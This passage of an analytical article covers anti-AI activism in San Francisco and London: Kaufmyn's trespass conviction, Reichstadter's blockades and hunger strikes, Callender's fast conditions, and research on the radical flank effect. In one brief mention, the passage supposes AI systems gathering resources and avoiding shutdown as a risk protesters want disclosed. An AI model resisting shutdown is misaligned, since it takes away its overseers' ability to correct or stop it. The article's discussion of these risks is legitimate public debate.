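Other protesters have run into the same problems. In *United States v. Schoon* (1991), a federal appeals court rejected the necessity defense for people who had disrupted a tax office in Tucson, Arizona, over American policy in El Salvador. The court ruled out the defense for "indirect civil disobedience", in which people break a law they don't object to, such as the law against trespassing, to protest something else. One reason it gave was that citizens can always petition Congress. California state courts don't have to follow that ruling, but the OpenAI blockade closely fits the court's description of indirect civil disobedience.

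None of this refutes Reichstadter's moral claim. The law has its own reasons for being strict, since otherwise anyone who sincerely expected a catastrophe could use the same defense, even with much worse evidence. But moral necessity also seems to require that the act have some chance of helping. His better moral argument doesn't depend on necessity. It is about refusing to go along with something terrible, and perhaps alerting other people to it.

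### Kaufmyn's trial

Kaufmyn's lawyer, Rose Mishaan, planned to argue necessity. It is unclear whether the judge, Michael Begert, let the jury consider that defense, because neither the District Attorney nor Gazetteer SF reported a ruling.

There are two indications that he did. Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, testified as an expert witness. His views on AI would have had little bearing on whether Kaufmyn trespassed, so the judge presumably allowed at least some evidence on necessity, though a judge can hear such evidence and then decide that it is too weak to put the defense to the jury. The Israeli news site ynet's *"הראשונה בעולם": בת 69 מחתה נגד בינה מלאכותית* (2026) also reported that the jury was not persuaded that her fear justified breaking the law. This suggests that the jury considered the defense and rejected it, but it could also be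 the journalist's interpretation of a guilty verdict.

The jury convicted her on all four misdemeanor counts: interfering with a business, trespassing with intent to interfere with a business, unlawful assembly, and refusing to disperse at a riot. District Attorney Brooke Jenkins announced the verdict on June 9, 2026. The statute behind the last count also covers people who stay at an unlawful assembly after police tell them to leave, and there was no riot in the ordinary sense.

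The offices being closed didn't help her much, because the trespassing count depends on intent and the protesters had announced theirs through a bullhorn.

Jenkins said the verdict rejected the idea that protesters can "endanger public safety as a means to an end". This is a stretch, because her office's own account describes a padlock, a sit-in and a refusal to move a few feet, and mentions no injury or threat. The sidewalk offer is a stronger point for her office, because it shows that Kaufmyn could have held the same protest legally in nearly the same place.

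Kaufmyn told Gazetteer SF that the verdict surprised her after Russell's testimony. "It really made me disappointed in humans," she said. But jurors may have believed Russell and still thought Kaufmyn should have stood on the sidewalk, so the verdict doesn't show that they dismissed the danger of AI.

According to Mishaan, Begert later dismissed the count of interfering with a business "because of first amendment issues". This may be because the statute exempts people engaged in constitutionally protected activity. Many reports missed the dismissal, and Democracy Now! still listed the charge in August, when she was in jail.

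### Seven days or 14

Begert sentenced Kaufmyn to 14 days in jail. She expected to serve seven, because each day in jail counts as two toward a sentence like hers. She reported to jail on Friday, August 14, 2026. IBTimes UK's *'Regain Your Humanity': First Person Jailed for Anti-AI Protest* (2026) reported the expected time in jail as a seven-day term, while Al Bawaba's *First person jailed for protesting AI is woman aged 69* (2026) gave the formal sentence and added that it came to about a week.

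She could have received up to a year, and had guessed she would get about 30 days. She also had to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters and pay fines and fees. She could work off the fines and fees with 128 hours of community service. Mishaan said they would challenge the stay-away order.

Eight months before Kaufmyn was jailed, Reichstadter was held in the same county jail, also because of a protest against OpenAI. Several outlets nevertheless called her the first person believed to have been jailed for protesting AI. He was in custody before trial, accused of breaking a judge's order. Kaufmyn was serving a sentence for the protest itself, so it would be more accurate to call her the first person known to have received a jail sentence for protesting AI.

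### Anthropic's doors, November 19, 2026

Five months after the verdict, Reichstadter blocked the doors of Anthropic's headquarters on Howard Street on the day the company's shares began trading. More than 100 people demonstrated outside, and there was also a protest in New York. The San Francisco demonstrators included Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had resigned in September and accused AI leaders of "gambling with our lives", KQED reported.

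Most of the crowd had left by 2:30 p.m., when Pho saw at least four people in handcuffs for blocking the front doors to the lobby. The remaining protesters chanted "Stop AI!" as police dragged one of them away. Officers then formed a wall in front of the entrance. Pho identified Reichstadter as one of the four people arrested.

This protest was better timed than the Saturday one at OpenAI. It was a Thursday, the financial press was paying attention, and Anthropic had just warned investors in writing that advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". A defendant trying to show that his fear was reasonable could now quote that warning from the company whose door he had blocked.

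He would still have trouble showing that he had no legal alternatives, perhaps more than before. The nonprofits' lawsuit against Anthropic and its rivals was already public, and about 100 people had just protested all day in front of the same building without being arrested. Police lieutenant Mark Moreno told Pho that the four would each get a ticket and a court date and then be released, so Reichstadter may yet get to make the argument to a jury himself.

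## The hunger strikes and what they achieved

### Thirty days on Howard Street

Reichstadter ate his last meal, chicken and pasta, on August 31, 2025. The next day he set up a folding chair and an A-frame chalkboard by an entrance to Anthropic's headquarters, so some accounts date the fast from August 31 and others from September 1. According to The San Francisco Standard, he took only water, vitamins and electrolytes. On the chalkboard he called on Anthropic to "Stop the Race to General Intelligence!" and kept count of the days of his fast.

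Reichstadter told the Standard that on the first day he gave the lobby's security guard a letter for Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Zhou dates the letter to September 2. In it, he asked Amodei to stop developing the technology and do everything in his power to stop the global race. If Amodei refused, Reichstadter wanted him to meet "face-to-face as a human being" and explain why he felt he had the right to put society in danger. In a public statement discussed in the *LessWrong* post *Hunger strike in front of Anthropic by one guy concerned*, he also asked the company's managers, directors and employees to repair the harm they had done and make sure the public knew about the danger.

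The meeting was a much smaller request than stopping, which would have meant giving up Anthropic's main business. A meeting would have taken Amodei perhaps an hour, and Reichstadter said he would fast until he got it.

He didn't get it. Morgan reports that Anthropic never responded and that Reichstadter stopped after 30 days. In his closing statement, as Morgan quotes it, he condemned a "malignant conspiracy" that flourished under the protection of "corrupt and inept governments", but gave no reason for ending the fast. It lasted about twice as long as his climate fast in Miami.

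### The fasts in London

Within a week of the start of Reichstadter's hunger strike, Michaël Trazzi, a filmmaker and former AI safety researcher, began a fast outside Google DeepMind's offices in London, where Denys Sheremet joined him. Trazzi fainted after about a week and stopped on the advice of two doctors. Sheremet carried on, and Reichstadter coached him on vitamins and electrolytes over FaceTime. The London protest ended before Reichstadter's.

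Trazzi made a narrower demand. His statement, reposted in *Hunger strike #2, this time in front of DeepMind* (Remmelt, 2025), asked DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, to say publicly that the company would stop developing frontier models if all the other major AI companies agreed to do the same. Trazzi worded the demand differently in Business Insider's *I'm on hunger strike* (2025), asking for a promise not to *release* another frontier model on the same condition. That promise would be weaker, since a company could keep training more powerful models and use them internally.

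Either version would have been much easier for a company to accept than Reichstadter's demand that Anthropic stop. A company that stops alone loses customers, staff and investors to its rivals, whereas one that promises to stop if everyone else does gives up nothing until the others agree, and then they all give up the same thing. Hassabis could have made the statement in an afternoon without changing DeepMind's plans.

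Critics saw this as the weakness of Trazzi's demand. The other companies were very unlikely to agree unless governments forced them to, so the promise would probably never take effect. One critic suggested that he ask DeepMind to lobby for a government ban instead. His defenders replied that an easy promise was worth asking for because it would be a publicity victory and would put pressure on the next company to match it. The defenders' argument seems stronger, though DeepMind didn't respond either.

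In June 2026, nine months after the fasts, Anthropic moved some way toward such a promise with a text on a coordinated slowdown, which Stokel-Walker (2026) covered in *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement*. There is no evidence that the fasts influenced it. A more obvious reason was that Anthropic's own models were getting much better at AI research.

### How a hunger strike can work

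The most direct way a hunger strike can work is through pressure. The person fasting gets weaker every day, and the public may blame whoever could end the fast but doesn't. Elliot Callender, who began a fast outside Anthropic in November 2026, said that a fast of more than 40 days would be "bad press" for the company. Ferreira (2026) used the remark as the summary of *Activists enter third day of hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco HQ*.

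The pressure a hunger strike creates depends on a real risk of death and on a public that thinks the demand is fair, so a fast that everyone expects to end safely gives its target little reason to act. Ten Irish republican prisoners starved themselves to death in 1981, after 46 to 73 days without food, and the British government still refused to give them political status.

A fast can also persuade people who have no power over the company, because few protesters would go without food for a month over a danger they didn't believe in. Trazzi wrote that people's actions didn't match the gravity of the problem, and that he was trying to bring his own into line with his beliefs. A fast shows that the protester is sincere, but it doesn't show that he is right or explain the argument for extinction risk to someone who has never heard it.

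Reichstadter also hoped to move the employees who walked past him. He told Sheremet the biblical story of Sodom, which God agrees to spare if Abraham can find ten righteous people there. "Let's see if there are 10 people of integrity at Anthropic," he said.

Trazzi gave practical reasons for choosing Anthropic in a comment under *Hunger strike in front of Anthropic by one guy concerned*. He agreed that it was the more safety-conscious company and that protesting outside a more reckless one might seem to make more sense. But he thought a hunger strike at Anthropic's entrance would cause more debate inside the company than it would elsewhere, because many of its employees cared about safety. He believed that such employees and Amazon, a major investor, had been the two main pressures on Anthropic over SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, in 2024. He also thought that Amodei would look inconsistent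 if he treated the protest badly after saying so much about AI risk, and that OpenAI would have removed Reichstadter sooner because of the blockades.

Anthropic was a sensible target, but no employee there is known to have resigned or changed course because of the fast. Jacob Coxon, the researcher who joined the demonstration at Anthropic in November 2026, resigned a year after the fast, when there were many other reasons to leave.

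### The objection from people who shared his fears

Some of the sharpest criticism came from effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Many of them consider AI a grave danger. One argued that a hunger strike has two possible purposes, coercion and attention. This one clearly couldn't coerce Anthropic, the critic said, and would get little attention because AI safety was not close to becoming a major public issue and Anthropic wasn't even the best-known AI company. The critic said the news would mostly reach people who already agreed, and might encourage some of them to harm themselves too.

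Other critics put the point about coercion as a dilemma. If the person fasting isn't willing to die, the company can wait. If he is, the company should still ignore him, and the movement loses someone who could have done more good alive. One critic who spoke to Reichstadter before the fast came away thinking he had no clear plan for how it would change anything and was fasting because it seemed the proper response to an emergency.

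The replies mostly defended the fast as a way of getting attention. One commenter had reviewed the evidence on large nonviolent protests and was about 90% confident that they work. He was very uncertain about hunger strikes because they are different, but he thought effective altruists were much too quick to dismiss them. Another argued that extinction had to become a respectable subject to discuss, and that one more person fasting might be worth more than one more researcher, since hardly anyone was fasting. Trazzi added that without Reichstadter he would probably not have gone to DeepMind.

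The critics were right about coercion, since Reichstadter didn't even get a meeting. Their prediction about attention holds up less well.

### What followed, and what the fast caused

Morgan lists Business Insider, Futurism and The Verge among the outlets that covered the fasts, and none of them is aimed mainly at people who worry about AI. TechSpot, a site for computer enthusiasts, also ran a story, *Activists launch hunger strikes outside DeepMind and Anthropic offices*. In the comments, one reader complained about the "hyperbolic" language but said the concerns were not simple fearmongering, given what social media had done to society. One comment is very weak evidence about public opinion, but it shows that the story reached somebody outside the movement.

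The attention did little to help Stop AI. Gazetteer SF described coverage of its members' protests, including the fast, as "scattered" and noted that the group was still struggling in San Francisco even as public anger about data centers grew. Reichstadter may have made more people aware of the danger without making many want to join him.

In March 2026, nearly 200 people demonstrated outside Anthropic and demanded that Amodei publicly commit to pausing AI development. They then marched to the offices of OpenAI and xAI. Trazzi, who helped organize the demonstration through a new group named Stop the AI Race, called it the biggest AI safety protest in American history. Reichstadter took part. The technology news site Futurism began its report by saying that his fast had "failed to pause development" of Claude.

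The fast probably contributed to this protest through Trazzi, who said in his first statement outside DeepMind that he was there to support Reichstadter. Six months later he was organizing a crowd at the address where Reichstadter had sat. But the fast shouldn't get credit for all 200 people, because Trazzi already worried about AI, and the crowd included former technology workers, researchers and members of Pause AI and QuitGPT, two groups that Reichstadter didn't found.

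Larger events followed without any obvious connection to it. KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026) covered an October rally outside OpenAI, part of a nationwide protest. On November 14, Stop the AI Race led more than 100 people on a two-mile march across San Francisco to ask for a treaty between the United States and China. Similar marches took place in other cities and countries. *Protest calls for AI treaty* (Middlebrook, 2026) describes a brass player, a papier-mâché handshake in the two countries' colors and a speaker from an environmental group who mostly talked about data centers. The San Francisco crowd was no bigger than the one in March, and by then people had many reasons to protest that they hadn't had in 2025.

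Reichstadter fasted again in September 2026 at San Francisco City Hall and asked the Board of Supervisors, the city's legislature, for an emergency order. Supervisors are elected, so they have more reason than a chief executive to worry about looking heartless, and some of the leading companies have their headquarters in the city. But San Francisco can't stop a worldwide race, and there is no sign that the board issued an order. The 2025 fast remains better known. Two months after the City Hall fast, Davis (2026) looked back in *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI Is Happening* and mentioned only the 2025 one.

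### Callender's eight conditions

Callender, who is 22, began his fast outside Anthropic on November 23, 2026, four days after police arrested Reichstadter at the same building. He had already demonstrated against Anthropic and OpenAI earlier in the year. His main target is recursive self-improvement. TechSpot's *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day* (2026) lists eight conditions and explains that any one of them would end the fast:

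1. Anthropic puts a warning headed "AI might kill everyone" on all its products.
2. Anthropic halts all AI research, development and training, and spends at least 80% of its cash and revenue on lobbying for a treaty.
3. Governments ratify a treaty that halts AI research, development and training.
4. California or the federal government uses executive powers to halt recursive self-improvement in the United States.
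5. Callender decides that his time would be better spent on something else, such as ways to improve human thinking.
6. Someone produces a credible new theory of how agents make decisions.
7. Civil infrastructure collapses for more than 72 hours.
8. His health falls below limits he has set for himself.

The warning would have to explain why AI systems with very different goals might all find it useful to gather resources and avoid shutdown (instrumental convergence). It would also have to describe the attack on Hugging Face and how long researchers have discussed extinction.

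Callender deliberately chose a first condition that, unlike Reichstadter's 2025 demands, Anthropic could meet by itself without giving up its business. The condition was a warning on every product, which Anthropic would find awkward to dismiss as false, having just told investors that advanced AI could pose existential risks. The company will probably still refuse, because a notice on every product would be far more damaging than a paragraph in a prospectus. Callender said that if Anthropic agreed, he would take the same demand to OpenAI.

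The health limit makes the fast safer but weaker as a threat, since Anthropic knows he intends to stop before he dies. This seems a good trade, because the fast had little chance of coercing the company anyway. The limit also gives him an honorable way to stop, whereas Reichstadter had promised to continue until he got a meeting and then had to end his strike without one.

A second protester, Sky Parker, joined for a planned four days. On Thanksgiving, several supporters sat with Callender around a table set with empty plates. Anthropic did not immediately answer Davis's request for comment. Callender was still fasting on December 2, his tenth day. He may have borrowed the idea from Reichstadter, since he used the same method at the same building, but the coverage doesn't quote him saying so.

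### Evidence from other movements

A larger hunger strike in the Bay Area had already failed. In May 2025, about three dozen Stanford students and staff fasted over the war in Gaza, planning to continue until administrators negotiated. The university refused, and they stopped after the last day of classes, according to KQED's *As Stanford Hunger Strike Over Gaza Ends, Students Say Protests Will Resume* (2025). Given that result, it is hardly surprising that Reichstadter, a lone outsider, couldn't get a meeting with Amodei.

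The climate movement offers better evidence on public opinion. In November 2022, members of Just Stop Oil, a British group, climbed gantries over the M25, the motorway around London, and repeatedly stopped traffic. Ostarek, Simpson, Rogers and colleagues (2024), in *Radical climate protests linked to increases in public support for moderate organizations*, surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,415 people before and after the protests. Support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate group that took no part, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. Support tended to grow among people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil.

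Researchers call it the radical flank effect when a group's extreme tactics make its moderate allies look more reasonable. The study had no comparison group that missed the news, and a United Nations climate summit took place that same month, so the blockade may not explain the whole rise. But *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports the same effect in two online experiments, with 2,772 participants in total, that randomly varied what people read about a movement's radical wing. Radical tactics raised support for the moderates, while radical demands alone did not.

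If the same thing happens with AI, Reichstadter's protests would mainly benefit Pause AI, whose American leader threw him out for wanting to break the law. Her public break with him might even help the group by making it easier to see how it differs from him.

There are good reasons to doubt that the effect is large here. Half the British public already supported Friends of the Earth, but most Americans have probably never heard of Pause AI. The M25 protests also disrupted huge numbers of drivers and led the national news, whereas a fast disrupts nobody and the best-documented OpenAI blockade took place at a closed office. These studies are therefore better evidence for what a large, widely reported blockade might do than for what a hunger strike might do.

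Cathy Rogers, who co-wrote the M25 study, thinks AI campaigners can learn from the climate movement because both deal with "things which are too terrifying to contemplate". She told Transformer, for its article *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, that a key lesson is to use different strategies and tactics. Some climate groups tried to change how the whole public thought, while others pushed for specific changes. That lesson supports having someone like Reichstadter in the movement, but not having everyone copy him.

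### Why so few people join him

*From hunger strikes to human barricades* (Pho, 2026) described a gap between how urgent AI safety advocates say the problem is and how willing they are to take drastic measures. At Anthropic on November 19, only a handful of the demonstrators blocked the doors.

Reichstadter regards the gap as a failure to act on what people claim to believe. *The case for civil disobedience for the AI movement*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the more strategic argument that the movement has to escalate to sit-ins, strikes and blockades because powerful companies that profit from the technology ignore repeated warnings from researchers and campaigners.

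People can believe AGI is dangerous and still not join a hunger strike or blockade. Some want to keep their access to lawmakers, and others work in research or at the AI labs and think they can do more there. Many doubt that either tactic would help. Neither has won Reichstadter a concession from an AI company, which partly supports their doubts but is a weaker reason for people who think the danger is urgent to do nothing at all.
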